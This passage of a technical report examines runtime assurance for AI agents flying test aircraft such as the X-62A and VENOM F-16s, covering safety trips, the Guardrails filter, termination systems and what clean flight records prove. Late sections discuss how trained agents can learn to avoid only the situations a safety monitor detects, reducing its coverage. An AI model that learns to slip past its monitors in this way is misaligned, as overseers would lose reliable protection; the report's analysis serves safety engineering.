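If the agent disables itself in a descending turn while the display still shows autonomy mode, the pilot may wait for the agent to recover although it is no longer flying the aircraft. The pilot could also make the opposite mistake and start to steer, believing the agent has disengaged when it has not. The abstract calls such confusion "potentially catastrophic".

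NASA had solved a similar problem on a piloted Cessna with two conventional autopilots, one certified and one for research. In *The NASA Urban Air Mobility Testbed Flight Research Aircraft*, Howell and Shelton described a switch that lights an indicator in front of the pilot and powers only the selected autopilot's motors, so the two autopilots can't move the controls at the same time.

The XQ-58A's transition manoeuvre also introduced risks that its designers had not foreseen. The abstract does not specify them, but the control diagram suggests one. The manoeuvre used the jet's speed, altitude, load, roll and pitch, but no information about other aircraft, so if the agent disengaged while turning away from the chase aircraft, the manoeuvre would level the wings and stop the turn.

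### "Effective but imperfect"

Bowers and Thomas reviewed the three groups of protections and concluded that the aircraft's own mechanisms would not have prevented every likely problem. The team could compensate with stricter test procedures, but these tended to be "heavy handed". In the dive example, raising the abort limit by 2,000 feet would give the remote pilot six more seconds, but it would also make that much airspace unusable in every test.

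Separate programmes had developed the jet and the agents before anyone combined them. The design was therefore fixed by the time of the analysis, and some problems got only "band-aids", so Bowers and Thomas recommended applying STPA during design. They don't report how often any of the safety layers acted in flight, so their verdict is based mainly on the analysis.

Hobbs and colleagues had done the analysis at that earlier stage for Have Leash, their hypothetical test of a neural network flying in formation. It avoids several of the XQ-58A's problems on paper:

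- The safety filter can change a permitted command that leads towards the lead aircraft or the geofence.
- The pilot and engineer can see whether the filter is active, intervening, off or faulty, and whose commands are reaching the aircraft.
- Before a test point starts, a check confirms that the aircraft is far enough from the geofence and the lead aircraft for the filter to work.
- Some test points use a scripted controller in place of the network, so the team can provoke the filter deliberately.

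The analysis did not determine how much room the filter needs inside the safety trips. If it has too little, the trips will keep ending tests that the filter could have handled. Have Leash also had an easier last resort than the XQ-58A, because if the filter failed to produce a command, control would pass to a pilot in the aircraft who could see outside.

### When several layers fail together

Suppose three layers each fail to stop a dangerous dive once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million dives. But if all three use the same altitude reading, and that reading is badly wrong in one dive out of 1,000, they fail together about that often. Adding a fourth layer that uses the same reading would barely change this.

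Runtime assurance depends on this kind of independence, as Ancel (2022) noted. In Have Leash, the network, the filter, the safety trips and the pilot's displays all receive the same position reports. Hobbs and colleagues therefore required both aircraft to check that the reported values were reasonable and to follow a contingency plan if they were not.

On the XQ-58A, the flight computer supplied the agent with the aircraft's state, so the agent's own trips were not fully independent of the aircraft's. If every onboard layer relied on one altitude source, single failures would have these effects:

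| Failure | Layers it weakens | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude reads too high | Both sets of trips and the remote pilot's display | The chase pilot's view and radio |
| Control link drops out | The remote pilot and manual disabling | Both sets of trips, but the transition manoeuvre has nobody to hand over to |
| Agent's software freezes | The agent's training and its own trips | The aircraft's trips and the test team |

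The chase pilot is valuable because he or she watches the jet by eye and doesn't rely on its sensors. But the chase pilot still has to warn the remote pilot by voice. Chase aircraft also make tests harder to scale up. Shield AI (2025) reported that when it flew two Firejet drones together in July 2024, the FAA required a chase plane for each.

Accidents with the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone with conventional software, show both kinds of shared failure. In June 2017, the crew of an RQ-4B switched off two of its four navigators after take-off, as was standard. One of the remaining two began to produce bad data, which the aircraft did not detect. The aircraft rolled almost upside down and dived until it broke apart over California, according to Air Force Times' *Faulty nav data caused drone to enter fatal dive break apart* (2018). A disagreement between two navigators can reveal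 a fault, but the computer can't determine which one is wrong without a third source or another check.

In August 2011, the controller of an EQ-4B, a Global Hawk that relays communications, lost every data link to the aircraft over Afghanistan. It flew on alone, then went out of control in ordinary turbulence and fell from 51,000 feet. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Questions Remain over Cause of Global Hawk Crash* reported that investigators found no clear cause. The lost links may not have caused the crash, but they left the controller unable to intervene.

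### Ending the flight of a large aircraft

Safeguard stops small drones by cutting their power, but a large aircraft with long wings can keep gliding without power. If it travels 20 m forward for every metre it descends, it can glide about 300 km from 50,000 feet, so its termination system also has to stop it from gliding.

A Global Hawk demonstrated this by accident on 29 March 1999. It shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its control surfaces for a spiral, as Time's *The Pentagon Capers* recounted. It rolled onto its back and dived into the California desert in front of its F-16 chase plane. The aircraft had been working properly. The programme manager told Norris that another team, more than 250 km away, was testing its own termination signal, and that the Global Hawk was high enough to receive it.

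Termination systems commonly require separate commands to arm and to destroy, so that one stray command does nothing. NASA's *Inadvertent activation of a flight termination system* (1999) reports that the Global Hawk received both, so this safeguard did not protect it. FlightGlobal reported that the signal came from a different training area, and that teams had to coordinate frequencies only within their own. Over flat ground, an aircraft can receive a transmitter about 250 km away at 12,000 feet and about 500 km away at 50,000 feet.

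An autonomous system avoids this danger if it decides aboard whether to end the flight and accepts no termination command by radio. NASA developed one for rockets, which may leave the range of ground stations or go astray too quickly for people to respond. The system compares satellite-navigation and inertial data with rules that the team sets before launch, according to NASA's *Autonomous Flight Safety System*. It flew on a two-stage sounding rocket in New Mexico in April 2006. Howell and Shelton wrote that a NASA project supported using the system to make air taxis safer, but they didn't report a termination test on an aircraft.

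Moving the termination decision aboard replaces one shared weakness with another, because a lost radio link no longer prevents termination but bad navigation data can. The aircraft also needs a large empty area below it. Ignoring air resistance, a jet that loses all lift at 10,000 feet and 200 m/s could travel up to 5 km horizontally before hitting the ground, compared with tens of metres for a small drone.

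### Uncrewed fighters and a crash in the trusted layer

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets intended to fly with crewed fighters. Two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in 2025. Their software is split into flight autonomy, which keeps the aircraft flying safely, and mission autonomy, which determines where it should go and what it should do there.

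In February 2026 the YFQ-42A flew with mission software from Collins Aerospace, and the YFQ-44A flew with Shield AI's Hivemind. The YFQ-44A took off and flew to a set point before Hivemind took over, according to Anduril's *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software* (2026). Later in the flight the aircraft switched to Anduril's own mission software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* calls these programs AI pilots but doesn't specify whether trained neural networks made the decisions on these flights.

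Separating the mission software from the safety-critical software lets companies update the first without changing the second, much as engineers could on VISTA. But this counts as runtime assurance only if something also checks the mission software's commands and can reject them. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, did not describe such a monitor. The commander of the Air Force's experimental unit said that the mission software first had to be shown to be able to stay in its airspace and avoid other aircraft, so safety seems to depend partly on that software.

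The monitor that Shield AI tested on small aircraft in 2025 could fill this gap. Logan wrote that the company intended it for aircraft as large as these prototypes.

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was destroyed. In *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), General Atomics attributed the crash to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. An autopilot needs both values to control pitch correctly. If the centre of gravity is further back than calculated, for example, the same control movement pitches the nose more sharply. The company's president told Aviation Week, in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, that the fault was in a new autopilot developed for the prototype.

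The failure was therefore in the autopilot, which is supposed to keep the aircraft safe whatever the mission software does. A monitor that rejected bad mission commands would not have helped, because it would have handed control to the same autopilot. General Atomics corrected the software, and the YFQ-42A was flying again by 21 May. Helfrich told Breaking Defense (*General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*) that the response supported the programme's choice to accept more risk in testing so that less would remain in operations.

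## Blended safety control and AI agents on F-16s, 2024 to 2026

On both the XQ-58A and the X-62A, a safety trip ends the experiment, and the crew has to fly back to the starting position and set up the test point again. This is appropriate for a controller that has gone wrong, but not for one that is supposed to work close to a limit, such as an agent chasing an opponent just above the minimum altitude.

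Suppose engineers want to test how an agent fights near a floor of 18,000 feet. If a trip disengages the agent when it dips ten feet below the floor, they don't see what it would have done next. They could train the agent to stay 1,000 feet higher so that the trip rarely acts, but then they wouldn't be testing it in the airspace just above the floor.

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues flew a safety filter called Guardrails on the X-62A. It lets an aircraft fly along a limit without ending the test. Singletary is the chief executive of 3Laws, which develops this kind of safety software, so the published results come from people with a stake in the method.

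### Predicting a turn and blending the commands

Guardrails needs a simplified model of the aircraft, a formula for each limit and a backup manoeuvre. The backup is a level turn through 180 degrees, to the left or right, whichever is shorter. Turning takes the aircraft away from a geofence, and holding its altitude keeps it off the floor and the ceiling. The filter repeats these steps throughout the flight:

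1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started the backup turn now.
2. It calculates how far each point on that path is from each limit. The smallest value is the margin, h. The margin is negative if the path breaks a limit or if the turn would not be complete by the end of the prediction.
3. It converts the margin into a number λ between 0 and 1, using λ = exp(−βh). If the margin is negative, λ is 1.
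4. It blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

u = (1 − λ) u_pilot + λ u_backup

The blended command specifies how many g to pull and how fast to roll. The engineers choose β, which determines how close the aircraft gets to the limit before the backup influences the command.

Take a jet flying straight at a geofence at 200 m/s, with a backup turn at 60 degrees of bank. The radius of that turn is 200² / (9.81 × tan 60°), or about 2,350 m, so the jet gets 2,350 m closer to the fence before it is flying parallel to it. Let the margin be the closest distance during the turn divided by the speed, and let β be 0.5. The pilot holds the wings level, while the backup calls for a roll of 30 degrees per second. Each row is a separate case, and the figures ignore the time needed to roll into the turn:

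| Distance to the fence now | Closest distance during the backup turn | Margin h | λ | Roll rate sent to the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,350 m | 2,000 m | 10 s | 0.007 | 0.2 degrees per second |
| 3,350 m | 1,000 m | 5 s | 0.08 | 2.5 degrees per second |
| 2,750 m | 400 m | 2 s | 0.37 | 11 degrees per second |
| 2,350 m | 0 | 0 | 1 | 30 degrees per second |

At a margin of 10 seconds the pilot would not notice the filter, and at zero the pilot's command has no effect.

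Now suppose the pilot commands a roll towards the fence at 20 degrees per second. This command and the backup's cancel when λ is 0.4, at a margin of 1.8 seconds, and the jet stops rolling. If the pilot demands 60 degrees per second, they cancel at 0.8 seconds. A stronger command brings the jet closer to the limit but never past it, because the backup has full control when the margin reaches zero. The pilot can therefore keep commanding a roll towards the fence and fly along the limit, which a safety trip would not allow.

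Singletary and colleagues prove that the blended command keeps the modelled aircraft within its limits whatever the pilot does. Unlike the spacecraft filters, their filter doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem at every step. An optimisation-based filter that used a predicted backup path would also have to calculate how the margin responds to small changes in each of the eight quantities that describe the aircraft, whereas Guardrails uses only the margin itself.

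The drawback of the simpler calculation is that the blend is not always the smallest change that would keep the aircraft safe. At a margin of 2 seconds, the blend applies 37% of the backup's command until the margin grows, even if the pilot is already turning away from the fence.

When several limits apply, the smallest margin sets λ. For load limits, the filter instead clips the commanded load to the permitted range, because in the model the aircraft's load never overshoots the command.

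### Five flights against the limits

The team flew 14 test points on five flights at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot was the primary controller throughout and deliberately tried to break the limits. Guardrails was both monitor and backup controller. It ran through the X-62A's System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation, the same route an AI agent's commands take.

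| Limits | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick, demanding far more than 4 g | The command stayed within the limit, but the measured load went over it by a fraction of a g |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling and then descend through the floor | The jet stayed between them but bounced gently near the limits |
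| Geofence | Flew straight at the fence, then rolled hard towards it for about 25 seconds | The jet turned parallel to the fence and stayed there |
| Geofence and floor | Flew at the fence with the nose about 5 degrees down | The jet banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up, keeping both limits |
| Geofence, floor and load | Attacked the limits repeatedly, in one test for 10 minutes | The jet stayed inside the fence and above the floor, with small load overshoots |

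The floor was about 16,000 feet above the ground, so the pilot could dive towards it aggressively without risking a crash if the filter failed. In the altitude test, λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. λ fell quickly to zero when the pilot flew away from the ceiling. In the geofence test, λ was close to 1 while the pilot rolled towards the fence, so the filter had almost complete control.

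The combined tests were harder because the jet can need the same lift to turn away from the fence and to stay above the floor. In one test, the jet banked to 75 degrees to avoid the fence. A level turn at that angle takes 3.9 g, so a jet limited to 4 g has almost no lift left to stop a descent. At 60 degrees, the same 4 g leaves 1 g of upward acceleration. Later in that test, the pilot turned hard towards the fence with the nose down and reached the floor at the same time. The pilot commanded a strong pull-up, and Guardrails allowed it up to 4 g, which was enough to keep the jet above the floor.

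### Overshoots and "100% success"

Singletary and colleagues report a "100% success rate" on the 14 test points, but their graphs show the measured load exceeding its limit. Both can be true if success means that the filter completed each test point as designed. The filter was designed to limit the commanded load, which stayed within 0.2 to 4 g, but the jet responded slightly differently from the model.

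In the model, the load rises quickly toward the commanded value at first, then more slowly, and never exceeds it. Real actuators and a real airframe can make the load overshoot slightly. If the command is to go from 1 g to 4 g and the overshoot is 5% of the change, the load peaks at 4.15 g.

An overshoot of that size was harmless because the X-62A's own load limit is 6.8 g. It would matter if engineers set the filter's limit right at the safety trip's threshold, because it would then trigger the trip and end the test, which the filter was meant to prevent. They could avoid this by clipping the command at, say, 3.8 g, or by using a better model of the actuators and adding a separate limit on the measured load. The paper's statement that Guardrails met the prescribed constraints "in all tests" overstates how well it kept to the load limit.

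Besides leaving out the actuators, the model ignores wind and treats the aircraft as a point whose nose always points in its direction of travel. Guardrails also did not control the jet's speed, and Singletary and colleagues mention rapid losses of speed during some tests. These losses can make the prediction unreliable, because the maximum load a wing can produce is proportional to the square of the speed. A jet that loses 30% of its speed can pull only about half as many g, which may be too few for the backup turn. The researchers suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

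The blend itself caused the bouncing near the altitude limits. When the pilot pushed towards the floor, the margin shrank, λ rose and the backup pushed the jet back up. The margin then grew, λ fell, and the pilot's command to descend took effect again. A smaller β would give the backup more influence near the limit and could damp this motion. Halving β to 0.25 raises λ from 0.37 to 0.61 at a margin of 2. But it also raises λ from 0.007 to 0.08 at a margin of 10, and the filter already began to act further from the floor than the team wanted. The team left the bouncing in so that the pilot would keep some control near the limits.

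None of these flights tested Guardrails on an AI agent, although the paper presents it as a supervisor for both human pilots and AI. The proof covers any command, whether it comes from a human or an AI. But it doesn't cover differences between the aircraft model and the real jet, and an agent could increase those differences by reversing its commands faster than a human would. An agent trained without the filter would also be unfamiliar with how the filtered aircraft responds near each limit. If it commands 6 g and gets 4, it may keep commanding 6, whereas a human pilot who feels the resistance can ease off.

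### HAVE REMY: dodging simulated missiles

AI agents flew the X-62A again in autumn 2025, in a Test Pilot School project called HAVE REMY. Students and Lockheed Martin trained agents to evade missiles. Aerospace America interviewed several participants.

Lockheed Martin produced dozens of agents and trained them in simplified simulations whose conditions varied at random. James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, said the hope was that the real aircraft's behaviour would fall within that variation. For example, an agent that can handle any delay from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds between a roll command and the jet's response in simulation should also handle a real delay of 0.3 seconds, even if nobody has measured it.

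The best agents moved on to more realistic simulations. In the last of these, the students sat in a simulated cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they would later experience in the air. At least five agents then flew, on about six flights. Each run went like this:

1. The two-person crew took off manually, then chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet and pressed "go".
2. The agent took control and reacted to a missile that existed only in software.
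3. The run ended when the agent had dodged the missile, the missile had hit, or the aircraft had exceeded a safety parameter.
4. The crew took over and set up the next run or landed.

Aerospace America does not report how often a safety parameter ended a run, or whether the aircraft disengaged the agent automatically in those cases or the crew did.

A fighter pilot would recognise most of the manoeuvres, such as weaving, or rolling upside down and pulling. The exception was a left turn. A pilot would bank left and pull, but the agent banked right and pushed, which lifted the crew out of their seats in negative g and ended in a dive. Wang called the flight "extremely nauseating".

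The manoeuvre does turn the aircraft left, because pushing reverses the wings' lift. But the reversed lift also points partly downwards. In a normal left turn at 60 degrees of bank and 2 g, the upward part of the lift balances gravity. With the jet banked 60 degrees to the right at −1 g, the downward part of the lift adds to gravity, and the jet accelerates downwards at 1.5 g. After three seconds it is descending at 44 m/s.

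The X-62A's limits allow loads down to −2.44 g, so an agent can fly a turn like this without causing a safety trip. The 0.2 g minimum that Guardrails enforced in its load test would have prevented the turn. The right minimum depends on the purpose of the test. A minimum of 0.2 g makes the flight more comfortable, but it also rules out manoeuvres that might help an aircraft escape, perhaps including some that human pilots have never tried.

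The participants agreed that the agents' skills had transferred from simulation to the real aircraft. They did not publish how many missiles the agents evaded, but that number would be a poor measure of the agents' skill because escape was impossible in some scenarios.

### HAVE HEAT: intercepts from live sensor data

During Air Combat Evolution, the X-62A's agents received their opponent's position from outside the aircraft. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School's HAVE HEAT programme tested agents that used a sensor on the jet itself, an infrared search and track pod that finds other aircraft by their heat. According to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026), the agents completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, steering the X-62A into position against a real T-38 jet trainer. Lockheed Martin supplied the agents and the pod, and completed the integration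 and ground tests in three months.

A real sensor adds a new source of error to the agent's decisions. An infrared sensor measures a target's direction precisely, but software usually has to estimate the distance, for example from how the direction changes as the aircraft manoeuvres. If the T-38 is 2,000 m away and the estimate is 20% too high, the agent receives a distance of 2,400 m. At a closing speed of 50 m/s, the X-62A would reach the T-38 eight seconds sooner than it would from the estimated distance.

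A monitor that used distance measurements from the same pod would have the same error. The crews of both aircraft could judge the separation by eye, and a position broadcast by the T-38 would be another independent check. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes the intercepts but not how the team kept the aircraft apart. Neither account gives the number of attempts, so a success rate can't be calculated from the 27 intercepts.

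### HAVE HOLIDAYS: a safety layer with user-set limits

The school ran HAVE HOLIDAYS the same month to test several technologies on the X-62A's new mission computer. According to Kohler, these included a third-party agent and "enhanced safety rules" to stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by its user. A U.S. Air Force photograph shows team members after a test mission on 29 April 2026.

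More detail appeared in October 2026. InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on coverage of an Air Force statement, identifies the tests within HAVE HOLIDAYS:

- HAVE DREIDEL tested software from 3Laws, Singletary's company, that is meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operators.
- HAVE BALLDROP put an autonomous agent from an outside developer on the aircraft. It came from xFACTOR, an Air Force Research Laboratory programme.
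- HAVE THANKS tested software that helps sensors recognise targets.
- HAVE SANTA tested an IBM chip, which ran a Lockheed Martin simulation that calculates many flight paths in parallel.

In the 2024 flights, the safety software supervised a human pilot. HAVE DREIDEL may have extended this to supervising an AI agent, but InternetUA doesn't identify the 3Laws software as Guardrails or name the primary controller in the test. Neither account reports how often the safety rules intervened, or whether the aircraft exceeded a limit despite them.

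Limits that the user can set would avoid the problem the XQ-58A team had with a cut-off they could not easily adjust.

Several smaller companies had already supplied agents for Air Combat Evolution before HAVE BALLDROP. InternetUA nevertheless describes HAVE BALLDROP as the first time the X-62A had carried an autonomous system from a developer outside the programme's traditional main contractors. The computer and the way outside software connects to it may have been the new elements in 2026.

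The X-62A is due to receive a radar and more computing power, and demand for it is growing. The Test Pilot School hoped to identify three research scenarios at a symposium in August 2026 for flights in fiscal years 2027 and 2028. By 13 October, when the Air Force announced the results, the school had more than 30 proposals.

### VENOM: an AI switch in ordinary F-16s

There is only one X-62A, so it can't test how several AI-flown fighters work together. To test this, the Air Force and DARPA modified F-16s at Eglin under a programme called VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model). Svan (2026) reports that six were modified.

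The added hardware and software form the VENOM Autonomy Kit, which connects an agent to the flight controls and mission systems. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*, the kit lets the agent control engine thrust as well as the control surfaces. Simulated fights to test the agents began in 2024 and had grown from one-on-one to two-on-two by spring 2025.

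The modified jets began flying in June 2026, with check flights to confirm they worked safely with the new equipment. The first flight under an agent's control followed in July, according to the U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. A human pilot handled the take-off and could take over at any time. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) adds that a pilot is always aboard and can start and stop specific algorithms.

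The primary controller is therefore the agent, and the known backup is the pilot. DARPA presents the switch between human and AI control as the feature that makes the experiments safe. Much less is public about the automatic protections:

| | X-62A | VENOM F-16s |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | One specialised test aircraft | Standard F-16s with an added kit |
| Original flight software | Stays in the original flight control computer | Core software unchanged, according to DARPA |
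| Pilot's means of disengaging the agent | Safety pilot's controls | Switch between human and AI control |
| Automatic limits | Safety trips on more than 200 limits | No published list |
| Public evidence for the limits | Decades of use with experimental software | A plan for simulator tests |

In April 2025, the U.S. Air Force planned to use a simulator to check that no command from the software flying the jet could take the aircraft past set limits. This is the right property to test, but the Air Force's and DARPA's announcements of the 2026 flights do not give the test results, the limits or what happens when the aircraft reaches one.

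Because the core software is unchanged, the jet should fly like any other F-16 once the pilot switches the agent off, and the evidence from decades of F-16 flying still applies. The unchanged software may also provide some automatic protection while the agent is flying. An F-16's normal control laws limit load and angle of attack, so an agent whose commands pass through them could not easily overstress the jet. They would not keep the jet inside its airspace or away from other aircraft. DARPA calls the interface "novel" but doesn't describe it in enough detail to confirm that the agent's commands pass through the control laws. In its announcement, DARPA also doesn't say whether the ground-avoidance system, Auto GCAS, stays active while an agent is flying.

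The kit also adds a part that can fail. The switch protects the pilot only if it reliably disconnects the agent from both the control surfaces and the engine. If the switch returned the stick to the pilot but left the agent controlling the thrust, the pilot would recover from a dive with the wrong power setting.

A pilot-operated switch is also slower than an automatic trip. If a pilot takes two seconds to notice a fault and react, a jet rolling at 180 degrees per second completes a full roll in that time. On the X-62A, a safety pilot watches the agent with another crew member aboard. The Air Force describes a VENOM test pilot taxiing out "solo", and that pilot has to monitor the agent, the airspace and the test alone.

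In *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program*, Kohler calls the X-62A a "sandbox" for developing software, backed by 30 years of onboard safety protections. The VENOM jets, by contrast, are for testing agents in numbers and with an operational fighter's equipment. They are central to DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which aims to develop AI for combat beyond visual range and eventually to let human pilots command teams of uncrewed aircraft.

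Valpiani told Aerospace America that the agents would follow much the same course as human trainees. After showing that they can handle basic flight, they would start with dogfights and move to one-on-one fights at increasing distances, first within visual range and then beyond it. Two-against-two fights would come next.

Safety is harder to ensure in two-against-two fights than in one-against-one fights because six pairs of aircraft have to stay apart instead of one. Agents also have to coordinate with a wingman while following the training rules. If a pilot or an automatic limit takes one jet out of the fight, its flight path changes suddenly while the other three are still manoeuvring around it, so a monitor would have to check the recovery manoeuvre against every aircraft nearby.

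## What the flight records can and cannot show

None of the published accounts of AI agents flying the X-62A or the VENOM F-16s reports an accident. How reassuring that is depends on how many flights there were, how alike they were, and how often the safety systems had to act.

### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose every flight has the same probability p of a failure, and no flight affects another. The chance that one flight goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n flights all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean series would happen only 5% of the time:

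(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the shortcut to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for series of more than 30 patients. Shorter series need the exact formula:

| Trials without a failure | Exact 95% upper limit | 3/n |
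|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 14 | 19% | 21% |
| 21 | 13% | 14% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 299 | 1% | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Officials reported no violations of the training rules in the 21 flights of Air Combat Evolution (ACE). If a violation counts as a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 13%, or roughly one flight in eight. The true rate may be far lower, but 21 flights are too few to show it. The formula can't be applied to safety trips, because nobody has published how many there were.

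The limit is about 19% for the 14 Guardrails test points. But the team flew them on only five flights, and test points on the same flight share the weather and the state of the aircraft. If each flight counts as one trial, the limit rises to 45%.

These limits ignore what engineers knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should include this knowledge, and that a deliberately cautious limit can lead to poor decisions later. A planner who took 13% as the expected rate would predict almost three failures in the next 21 flights and might cancel a sound programme. If the team instead counts its simulations and ground tests as 200 clean flights, the limit falls to about 1.3%. Most of that drop comes from the 200 assumed flights, so the team has to justify that number.

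### Why the flights were not equal trials

The formula assumes that the same system flies every time, but FLYING reported that ACE's engineers retrained the agents daily. If the 21 flights had tested seven versions three times each, the newest version would have only three clean flights, which gives a limit of 63%. One clean flight gives a limit of 95%. Earlier flights still provide some evidence about the newest version, because successive versions probably behave alike in most situations, but the formula can't determine how much weight to give them.

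The team also chose the conditions, and left nose-to-nose engagements until last, as DefenseScoop reported. This is good practice, but it can leave the most dangerous manoeuvre with the fewest trials. The same agent's record can therefore look better or worse depending on the test plan. Suppose an agent fails only in nose-to-nose passes, on one in ten of the flights that include them. Its chance of completing 21 flights without a failure is 73% if three of them include such passes, and 11% if all of them do.

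### Targets beyond the reach of testing

In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, compared the length of feasible tests with the reliability that life-critical systems need. Designers have traditionally aimed for a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion, for missions of one to ten hours. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to wait, on average, for the first failure of a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions:

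| Copies under test | Average time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

AI agents flew the X-62A for about 17 hours in December 2022. Even if no failures occurred in that time, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be 3/17 per hour, or about one failure every six hours. An aircraft carrying passengers might have to meet a target of one failure in a billion hours, a rate about 180 million times lower, although a test aircraft with a safety pilot does not.

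Simulation can supply more hours. Shield AI's agents fought millions of simulated dogfights a day. If each fight lasts three minutes, a million fights a day amount to 50,000 hours, and a billion hours would take 55 years. Simulation also cannot show failures caused by differences between the simulator and the jet.

Another way to estimate reliability is to extrapolate from how much it improves as bugs are removed. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which removing bugs reduced one program's failure probability from 98% per input to 0.08%. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Finding the last of them would take an average of 340,000 years, because bugs that rarely cause failures are hard to detect. DO-178C, the airborne software standard, gives no guidance on predicting reliability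 from development data. Its reason, quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, is that the available methods did not give results "in which confidence can be placed".

### Four different claims

No system is dependable in every respect, so a useful claim has to specify what the system will do and under which conditions, as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) put it. "The AI flew safely" can mean at least four things:

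| Claim | Data that would support it | What officials and researchers have published |
|---|---|---|
| The agent flies well | Successes and attempts in each kind of task | No win rates, and 27 intercepts without the number of attempts |
| The agent is safe alone | How often it would break a limit without protection | No pilot takeovers in the ACE dogfights, but no count of safety trips |
| The safety system works when called on | Results of real trips and of deliberate attacks on the limits | 14 Guardrails test points, and long use of the X-62A's trips without counts |
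| The whole system is safe | Accidents and near misses per hour in realistic conditions | No accident, but few hours |

A flight on which the backup never acts supports the claim that the agent is safe without it, but doesn't test the backup. Suppose a fault has disconnected the safety trips without anyone noticing, and the agent would break a limit on one flight in 100. There is still an 81% chance that 21 flights pass without an incident.

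Deliberate attacks test the filter. In the Guardrails flights, a human pilot kept pushing towards the limits, so the filter had to act many times in a few hours. An agent might take months to trigger the filter as often by accident. But those flights supported only the third claim, and only for the kinds of attack the pilot tried.

### When evidence about the monitor carries over

The best argument for runtime assurance is that the monitor can stay the same while the agent changes. The Air Current reported that the X-62A's safety trips, proven in the late 1990s, did not change when the aircraft received new computers and AI agents. Evidence about the trips can therefore accumulate over decades, even if each agent is replaced after a day.

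A monitor's test record can save a lot of flight time. Suppose a monitor has recovered the aircraft in all of 1,000 deliberate tests, which puts the upper limit on its failure probability at 0.3%. If a new agent triggers it once every 10 hours, the monitor should fail to protect the aircraft at most about once in 3,300 hours. Showing that rate directly would take 10,000 hours without such a failure for every new agent. With the monitor's record, the team only has to fly each agent long enough to measure how often it triggers the monitor.

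The trigger rate is part of the safety evidence because an agent that triggers the monitor once an hour would go unprotected ten times as often, or once in 330 hours, even if the monitor works as well as before.

The calculation also assumes that the monitor is equally likely to succeed whichever agent triggers it. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested this assumption on simulated cars. A neural network drove, and a conventional monitor used laser measurements to detect obstacles and brake. The researchers saved five versions of the network during training and ran each in 2,400 scenarios, without the monitor and then with it. They defined coverage as the share of the network's crashes that the monitor prevented.

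| Network and traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2, normal | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Version 5, normal | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Version 2, twice as many vehicles | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Version 5, twice as many vehicles | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

Version 5 drove better than version 2, but when the monitor was used, the car crashed more often with version 5. Version 5 had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could prevent, so a larger share of its remaining crashes were ones the monitor could not prevent. Someone who assumed that the monitor still prevented the same share of crashes would have underestimated version 5's crash rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic conditions.

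The cars were far worse than any real product, and Terrosi and colleagues offered the numbers only to show that the effect can occur. It could also occur in aircraft. In the NF-15B simulations, the monitor tripped at 6 g, but a sudden command still carried the load to about 10.5 g. A record of successful trips during gentle pulls would not have revealed this. An agent that rolls or reverses its commands faster than its predecessors could cause the same problem, even with a monitor that had always worked before.

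Training may further reduce the monitor's coverage. An agent that loses reward whenever the monitor acts learns to avoid the situations the monitor detects, but this penalty does not teach it to avoid the ones the monitor misses. Terrosi and colleagues left open whether using the monitor's alerts in training would have this effect.

A change of agent matters less when the monitor has a proof. The proof treats the primary controller as a black box, so within the model it holds for every agent. The remaining failures come from differences between the model and the aircraft, and a new agent may fly where those differences are larger. The strongest argument for runtime assurance therefore still holds only if the new agent triggers the monitor in states like those already tested. If every earlier activation happened above 250 knots and a new agent causes one at 180 knots, the team needs to test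 recovery at low speed before it relies on the old record.

### What a test report should contain

A team could publish most of the necessary data without revealing tactics or win rates:

- Hours under AI control, for each software version and type of manoeuvre.
- Attempts as well as successes, including runs that the team stopped early.
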